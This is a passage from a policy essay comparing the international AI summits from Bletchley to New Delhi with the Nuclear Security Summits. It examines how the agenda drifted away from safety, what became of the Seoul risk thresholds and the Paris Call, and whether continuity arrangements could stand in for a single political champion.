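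Switzerland could hardly supply a champion, because its presidency passes to another member of the Federal Council every January. Parmelin will no longer be president when the Geneva summit takes place.

### What the declarations cover

The change of agenda is plain when the four main texts are set side by side.

| Text | Severe risks from advanced AI | Economic opportunity | Public-interest uses | Development |
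|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | The main subject | Acknowledged at the start | Named briefly, including health and education | A passage on helping poorer countries build capacity |
| Seoul, 2024 | One of three goals, linked to scientific cooperation on safety | Innovation as a second goal | Treated as part of innovation and inclusion | Inclusion as a third goal |
| Paris, 2025 | Little beyond credit to the first two summits | Innovation, jobs and open markets | A new platform for public-interest AI | Wider access, to narrow digital divides |
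| New Delhi, 2026 | None named; three sentences on security and trust | A pillar of its own | Science and social services | Access to AI resources, the first pillar discussed |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and said their developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. The governments took on no specific duties themselves.

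By contrast, the New Delhi text never uses the words "risk" or "safety". Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and mentions the need to better understand "potential security aspects". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and in six places the participants only "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook. The nuclear communiqués also contained qualifiers, but they at least named the reactors that governments should convert.

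The change in priorities is a decline only to those who think severe risk should be the main subject. A government without a frontier AI company may care far more about affordable computing power and trained staff, which the New Delhi text covers at some length and the Bletchley text barely mentions.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk from one of their models would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to publish safety frameworks explaining this by the French summit. Ministers also promised to work on risk thresholds. According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed to define these "red-lines" in Paris.

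Companies kept part of the promise. In the week before the Paris summit, Meta published a framework and Google DeepMind revised its own. The timing resembles the bunching of uranium shipments around the nuclear summits, and it suggests that a summit date can still prompt action when the new host has other interests. Velasco and colleagues add that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI drew on commitments made at the summits, so some of this work continued outside them.

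Governments did not produce the common thresholds. The countries that signed in Paris only noted the earlier voluntary commitments, and Macron and Vance both spoke mainly about business opportunities. A year later, thirteen developers announced a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Anantam IAS's *AI Impact Summit 2026 New Delhi*, a guide for candidates in India's civil service examinations. The New Delhi Declaration does not address thresholds, and each company still decides for itself how much risk is too much.

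The nuclear summits, by contrast, kept to the same subject, so governments reporting in Seoul could still be judged on the promises they had made in Washington. After four AI summits, the question of which accountability mechanisms would make commitments meaningful was still open, and participants at a civil-society workshop on the 2027 summit discussed it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

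### Sunak, Macron and Modi

Sunak meets most of the tests of a champion, but not persistence. He proposed the series, gave it his own time, brought the United States and China to the same meeting and funded a national institute to test models. His government announced at Bletchley that South Korea and France would host the next two meetings. He lost the general election of July 2024, six weeks after Seoul. The next British government declined to sign the Paris statement, although it said it agreed with much of it.

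Macron has the longest record in AI diplomacy. He was already president in 2018, when France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible development. He hosted the Paris summit in 2025 and, unlike most hosts, continued the work afterwards. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, he urged rich democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI (WGAU, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar plea there.

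Macron's goals for these meetings have changed, however. In February 2025 he was mainly promoting investment. By 2026 he was warning about dangerous models, a subject that had taken up little of the declaration at his own summit. He has consistently championed French leadership on AI, but AI safety only more recently. Obama's goal in 2016, by contrast, was recognizably the one he had announced in Prague. Macron's second term ends in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

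Modi co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, so he has given the series more time than most leaders have. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported the claim that the world had accepted his "human-centric AI vision". The declaration commits its signatories to nothing, so their signatures are poor evidence for that claim. When Parmelin visited New Delhi in October 2026, he called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). It is too early to know whether Modi will keep spending time on the summits now that India's turn as host is over.

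None of the three has yet been a champion in the full sense. An election explains this better than the rotation of hosts in Sunak's case, because he also co-chaired the second summit and lost office only weeks later.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron held another meeting in Paris, outside the summit series. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), about 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which returns to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. Its first part covers dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

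Those who signed made three main promises:

- **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing the most capable models and managing their risks, and will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose known risks and keep the ability to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Alerts.** Governments, companies and researchers will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

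The shutdown promise is fairly specific by the standards of the AI summits. On outside testing, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", the kind of wording that weakened the nuclear communiqués. The Call sets no deadlines or date for checking progress. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits, and that the French group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not fill their main gap.

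The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and describes the text as open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese firm Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies.

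The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, so Macron overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". Of the ten developers that had backed safety testing at Bletchley three years earlier, only Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed.

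The Call resembles a gift basket because willing governments went ahead without the rest. Companies also signed the same text as governments, which never happened at the nuclear summits. But the countries that joined a gift basket in The Hague knew that their leaders would meet again on the same subject in two years. The Call has no such meeting, and India, Switzerland and the Emirates, which have hosted or will host the three summits after Paris, were not among its signatories in November.

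Other leaders may take up the subject elsewhere. On the day of the Call, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, thanked Macron for his work and said AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

### The case for changing hosts

The AI summits have continued after their early leaders left office, and they have willing hosts until 2028. Sunak was out of office within a year of Bletchley, and South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon in April 2025, less than a year after Seoul. No government has offered to hold a Nuclear Security Summit since Obama's last one. Velasco and colleagues count the ability to meet regularly without a formal structure among the AI summits' strengths.

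The number of countries adopting the summit declaration has also grown, from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, and many of the newcomers are developing countries. As host, India put the concerns of poorer countries first, which gives their governments more reason to regard the result as their own. Critics said the nuclear summits lacked this kind of shared ownership.

Changing hosts also means that the series does not depend on how one leader gets on with the others. Tobey thought that Obama's poor relationship with Putin may have helped to keep Russia away in 2016. Adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. An American president probably could not have persuaded the same group of countries to sign. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris, but endorsed the New Delhi text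 a year later under a different host.

A new host brings its own disputes. Pakistan attended the first nuclear summit in Washington but is missing from the New Delhi list, most likely because of its relations with India. But the next host will not have the same disputes, so a country that stays away once can easily return.

Changing hosts also has practical advantages. A country of moderate size can afford to hold a summit, since the Swiss estimate for the main event is about CHF 6 million. A new host can also respond to new concerns, which matters more for AI than for uranium because AI has changed a great deal since Bletchley, while the physics of a gun-type bomb has not changed since 1945.

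### The case against it

The New Delhi Declaration's broad support is less impressive than it looks, because governments gave up almost nothing by endorsing it. The text that ninety countries accepted does not mention risk, and only nine signed one about loss of control. A serious warning can still win broad support. The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, though no later host has persuaded them both to repeat it.

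Each new host also has to learn the job. Velasco and colleagues write that the model relies heavily on the host's ability to organize a complex event quickly and secure commitments. Britain and South Korea knew a good deal about AI safety, they add, but later hosts might know less. Before the Paris summit, they warned that the series' focus could drift, and they proposed ways for consecutive hosts to plan together. Many of them work on AI safety and wanted it to remain the core subject, so they were not neutral about what counts as drift. The focus did move away from safety, as they had predicted.

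The hosts have worked together a little. Britain helped run the Seoul summit, India helped run the one in Paris, and Switzerland prepared its bid with India. This helped with logistics but did not keep the agenda consistent. The subject Britain chose as first host clearly carried over only to Seoul, where Britain was still involved, and that continuity ended when France took charge.

The hosts have also used the summits to attract investment. Macron announced €109 billion, and the New Delhi summit produced announcements of more than $200 billion in expected investment. Seeking investment is legitimate, but a host that hopes to attract AI companies is in a poor position to press them over unkept safety promises.

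The meetings have also become less frequent. In September 2024 Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected AI summits every six to twelve months to coordinate a system of government testing for frontier models. The gaps between summits have instead grown from about six months to about nine and then to a year, and the next will be sixteen months. That is still shorter than the two years between nuclear summits. A long gap does little harm if officials keep working on the same task, but if the next host may drop a promise, the gap mostly gives people time to forget it.

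It is unclear how much of this resulted from changing hosts. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, with an administration hostile to AI regulation, and governments were competing harder for AI investment. A permanent British or American host would have faced the same pressures and might well have changed the agenda too. France's priorities moved from investment to loss of control in less than two years under the same president. Keeping the same host would therefore not have guaranteed consistent priorities, but that host would have found it harder to ignore its own earlier promises. The thresholds promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit, for which France had set its own priorities.

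## Keeping a summit series on course without one champion

A summit series has continuity if three things carry over from one meeting to the next:

- **The same subject.** Leaders keep working on the problem they began with.
- **The same people.** Officials who prepared one summit help to prepare the next.
- **Follow-up.** Someone asks at each summit what became of the promises from the previous one.

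Under Obama, the nuclear summits kept the same subject from his Prague speech to the last communiqué, Holgate worked on every meeting, and governments reported on their earlier pledges. But Obama was not responsible for all of this. The progress reports, for instance, began under South Korea's chairmanship. A summit series can evidently get some of its continuity from arrangements that don't depend on one champion.

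The AI summits lost their champion and a lead negotiator before their subject changed. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led Britain's work on Bletchley and was one of its two lead negotiators for Seoul. He left his post in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the election. The subject changed at the Paris summit seven months later, and the risk thresholds promised in Seoul were not ready by then.

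### Troikas, sherpas, staff and plans

De Zoete later helped write the memo by Velasco and colleagues, which sets out the options for the AI series in the most detail. The copy posted online in January 2026 still describes the Paris summit as upcoming, so its proposals do not reflect what happened there or in New Delhi.

In a **troika**, the previous, current and next hosts plan together. The G20 works this way, without a permanent institution. Each government belongs to the group for three summits in a row, so it can learn the job before hosting and advise its successor afterwards. A troika is therefore fairly good at keeping the same people involved, but it protects the summits' subject and promises only while one of the three hosts cares about them. If the AI summits had used a troika from the start, Britain would have left it after Seoul, but South Korea would still have been a member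 in Paris and could have asked about the thresholds.

The hosts of the nuclear summits cooperated much as a troika would, though it is unclear whether they formally set one up. Samore shared the chair with Kim Bong-hyun at Helsinki, and all three host countries sponsored the 35-nation pledge in The Hague. The United States would have qualified for a troika at every summit, because it was the host in 2010 and 2016, the previous host in 2012 and the next host in 2014. The nuclear record therefore cannot show whether a troika without a committed American president would have kept the series on course.

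A **standing sherpa network** consists of officials whom each government keeps working on the subject between summits. In *Nuclear Security Summits – A Model for Multilateral Diplomacy*, NTI president Rohlfing (2016) calls the relationships that the summits created among officials "an invaluable and intangible resource". Rohlfing adds that tying the talks to a summit date helped governments pace them and show results on time. The Contact Group kept the network but had no such date, and senior officials gradually stopped taking part. The AI summits have dates, and hosts are lined up until 2028, but each host has put together its own team.

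A **core team** is a small staff that stays with the series as the host changes. Unlike sherpas, who speak for their governments, it would work for the series itself, keeping records and a list of who had promised what. Velasco and colleagues favour this option and suggest a small permanent unit alongside the host's own staff, which governments could enlarge later. Deciding who pays for the team and where it is based is a political choice. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, does similar work for the G20, but Velasco and colleagues call its role controversial and note that China is not a member.

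In a **multi-year plan**, several hosts agree in advance on the main subjects and the results they want. The model is the European Union's rotating presidency, in which three successive governments together draw up an 18-month agenda. Each host still decides what its own meeting should produce. Of the five arrangements, this one most directly keeps the summits on their subject, and it can also provide follow-up if it sets dates. Obama's four-year goal did some of this for the nuclear summits. When Velasco and colleagues wrote, AI summits took place about every six months, so an 18-month plan would have covered three of them. Now that the gaps are longer, a plan for three hosts would have to run about two years or more, and it would need regular revision because AI changes quickly.

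A **permanent secretariat**, with its own staff and budget and no single host to answer to, could track promises better than the other arrangements. Governments usually create an organization by treaty, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings. The AI summit series would have to do this in reverse, after its members had become used to working without rules. Velasco and colleagues also see a risk in standard procedures, which would leave leaders less room to shape the summits. That freedom is part of why leaders have put effort into them.

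A secretariat can remind governments of their promises but cannot make presidents care about them. The IAEA, for example, has a large permanent staff, yet its 2024 nuclear security conference drew fewer ministers and ended without a declaration.

| Arrangement | Same subject | Same people | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | Yes, while in office and still interested | Usually | Yes, by asking at the next summit |
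| Troika | Only if one of the three hosts insists | For three summits | Only if the hosts want it |
| Standing sherpa network | Weak | Yes | Yes, if a leaders' meeting is coming |
| Core team | Weak | Yes | Keeps the list of promises |
| Multi-year plan | Yes | No | Yes, if it sets dates |
| Permanent secretariat | Weak | Yes | Thorough, but without power to enforce |

No single measure in the table replaces a champion, so a series would have to combine several. Velasco and colleagues propose a troika, a core team and a multi-year plan, and would also split each summit into two tracks. In one, a core group of governments would always discuss the most capable AI systems, with the leading companies taking part. In the other, the host would choose the themes and invite more countries. The split is a sensible response to the complaint that summits with a fixed subject ignore poorer countries,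 though it would leave most of those countries out of the discussion of advanced AI.

Under the proposal, only members of the core group could host, and Switzerland is not among the fifteen countries on the provisional list. Geneva could not have hosted the 2027 summit under that rule, even though the proposal also recommends neutral venues so that rival AI powers will attend.

### What the AI series has already

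The AI summits now have part of a troika. When Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host in 2027, he also said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates on its 2028 summit, Swissinfo reported. The Emirates thus had about two years' notice, as Velasco and colleagues had recommended. India has also stayed involved. The office of the Indian government's scientific adviser and Swissnex, the Swiss science network, held an official pre-summit meeting in Bengaluru, according to the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage* (2026). Participants discussed data sharing, the energy use of data centres and access to computing power. The newspaper's account mentions no review of earlier summit promises, so the cooperation seems to have carried over people and some of India's themes, but not follow-up on those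 promises.

#### The scientific report

The most durable product of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley, is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The countries at Bletchley mandated the series, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, up from 75 for an earlier one. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each named someone to its advisory panel. The team also publishes shorter "Key Updates" between editions and has released a second one.

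The report has covered the same subject even as the summits' focus changed, and Bengio has led it under several hosts. He has stayed with the process much as a champion would, but he cannot call a meeting of leaders. The report also does little for follow-up because it makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government notes on its page about the *International AI safety report 2026*, so nobody can use it to check whether a government has kept its promises.

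The International AI Safety Report also depends heavily on one country. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the report. A future British government could end that support, much as a new president can lose interest in a summit. The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has issued a *Preliminary Report*. A UN panel depends less on a single government, but it could compete with Bengio's team for experts and attention.

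#### The testing institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and in 2024 these institutes formed an international network that is still active. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first joint guidance on testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Japanese and Korean institutes also held a smaller meeting, their first joint technical workshop, which brought together 30 people on 8 and 9 October, as Akinai (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

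The network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The list has not changed since Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo in early 2025, so the Trump administration has kept the United States in the network despite its opposition to international rules. The network has changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the later summits did.

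The network keeps the same people working on largely the same subject, but its links with the summits are weakening. The earlier hosts, Britain, South Korea and France, all belonged to it or helped found it. India, Switzerland and the Emirates, which host from 2026 to 2028, are not members. China is not a member either, and Velasco and colleagues warned that relying too much on the network could make China feel excluded from the summits.

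In 2024 Belfield sketched how an international AI agency might grow out of this work. Governments would run the first tests of frontier models, develop the network of institutes, agree on safeguards at the AI summits and then monitor whether countries complied. By late 2026 the testing and the network were well under way, but the process had stalled at agreeing on safeguards, the first step that needs leaders to take part.

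#### The companies' promises

The safety commitments that companies made in Seoul are the weakest of the three, but they prompted some companies to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues add that the summits gave safety teams more influence inside their companies, much as Holgate thought the nuclear summits had helped experts inside governments.

But nobody in the series is responsible for checking them, and companies have not checked one another instead. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two willing companies could not quite reach such an agreement, a dozen are unlikely to do so unless governments push for it.

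### Does the series need its own Obama?

Velasco and colleagues write that sustained political will matters more than any particular design, and suggest that the early AI summits may have owed their high-level support to the determination of British and French leaders. The conclusion that the series therefore needs a champion who will stay with it assumes that the drift in its agenda does harm, that a leader could stop it, that such a leader exists and that others would follow.

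#### Is the drift harmful?

A change of subject is not always a loss, since many governments cared more about India's themes than about frontier models. Other forums have also taken up some of what the summits dropped. In early 2025, Velasco and colleagues wrote that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. The United Nations then held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to La Télé, it drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The United States and China began talks on AI that September, around the time of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House. These talks matter for severe risks because most of the leading models come from the two countries.

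Losing track of promises is harder to defend than changing the theme. A host may have good reasons to choose a new theme, but companies should still answer for what they promised under the old one. If commitments lapse whenever the summit moves, companies and governments can promise almost anything with little consequence. None of the newer forums has taken over the Seoul thresholds. This part of the argument for a champion is sound, but it supports a narrower goal than returning the whole series to a focus on safety.

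#### Could a leader stop it?

Obama's record suggests that one leader could keep a summit series on course, but he hosted two of the four nuclear summits and picked the other two hosts. No leader in the AI summit series has that much control. A leader who is not hosting can attend, speak and question the others, but cannot write the agenda. Macron held his November meeting on dangerous AI outside the series.

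A leader can also be committed to a process without staying committed to its subject, as Macron's change of priorities shows. Leaders have less direct power over the outcome in AI, because private companies own the models.

Without controlling the agenda, a persistent leader could still do a good deal for follow-up. A president or prime minister could attend every summit and ask in front of the other leaders what had become of the thresholds, which would make it embarrassing to have no answer.

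#### Who could it be?

Current policy makes it very unlikely that an American president will champion a summit series on AI, though one would be the obvious candidate because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. Linford (2026) reports in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such rules at about the same time.

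The Trump administration does act on dangerous models at home. At its request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, add that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. The administration evidently takes some of the risks seriously but prefers to deal with them through American companies and directly with China. Even if Trump changed his mind, he leaves office in January 2029 and could attend at most the summits in Geneva and the Emirates.

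Other leaders face similar limits. If the summits are held yearly, four of them starting with Geneva would run until about 2030. Macron's term ends before the Geneva summit, the Swiss presidency changes every year, and Modi and Burnham both face elections by 2029. Few elected leaders can count on the almost seven years Obama had between Prague and his last summit.

Xi has no term limit, so it would be easiest for him to stay with a summit series for many years. But he has backed a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese state broadcaster's *국제 인사들, AI 거버넌스 관련 "중국의 실천은 중요한 근거 제공"* (CRI, 2026) carries a headline in which he calls it an important milestone in the history of AI. If China builds up its own organization, Xi has less reason to spend time on a series that others host.

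#### Would others follow?

Many governments came to the nuclear summits to meet Obama. Leaders already come to the AI summits for the investment and the technology, so no champion is needed to attract them. A champion would instead have to persuade them to spend their time on promises and risks, which is harder than getting them to attend.

The response would likely depend on the champion's nationality. An American would have the most influence over the companies, but some countries would again see the summits as an American project. A Chinese champion would probably meet resistance in Washington, given the split that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes. A European might be acceptable to more governments but would have little power over the main developers. Macron's Paris Call won a substantial following but could not set terms for the whole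 industry.

The argument therefore fails mainly as practical advice. A champion might well help, but nobody in office in late 2026 has the interest, influence and time. Waiting for one would leave the most damaging problem, the lack of follow-up, unsolved for years, although a host could fix much of it alone.

Hosts control the format of their summits, and the Swiss government has said it wants initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". Switzerland could hold a session in Geneva where companies and governments report on their promises from Seoul and New Delhi, and could publish a common reporting template beforehand, which the nuclear progress reports lacked. The Swiss Federal Council has also ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda, so it should be freer than some earlier hosts to ask AI companies uncomfortable questions. If the Emirates agreed before Geneva to hold the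 same session in 2028, the companies would know that they would be asked to report again.
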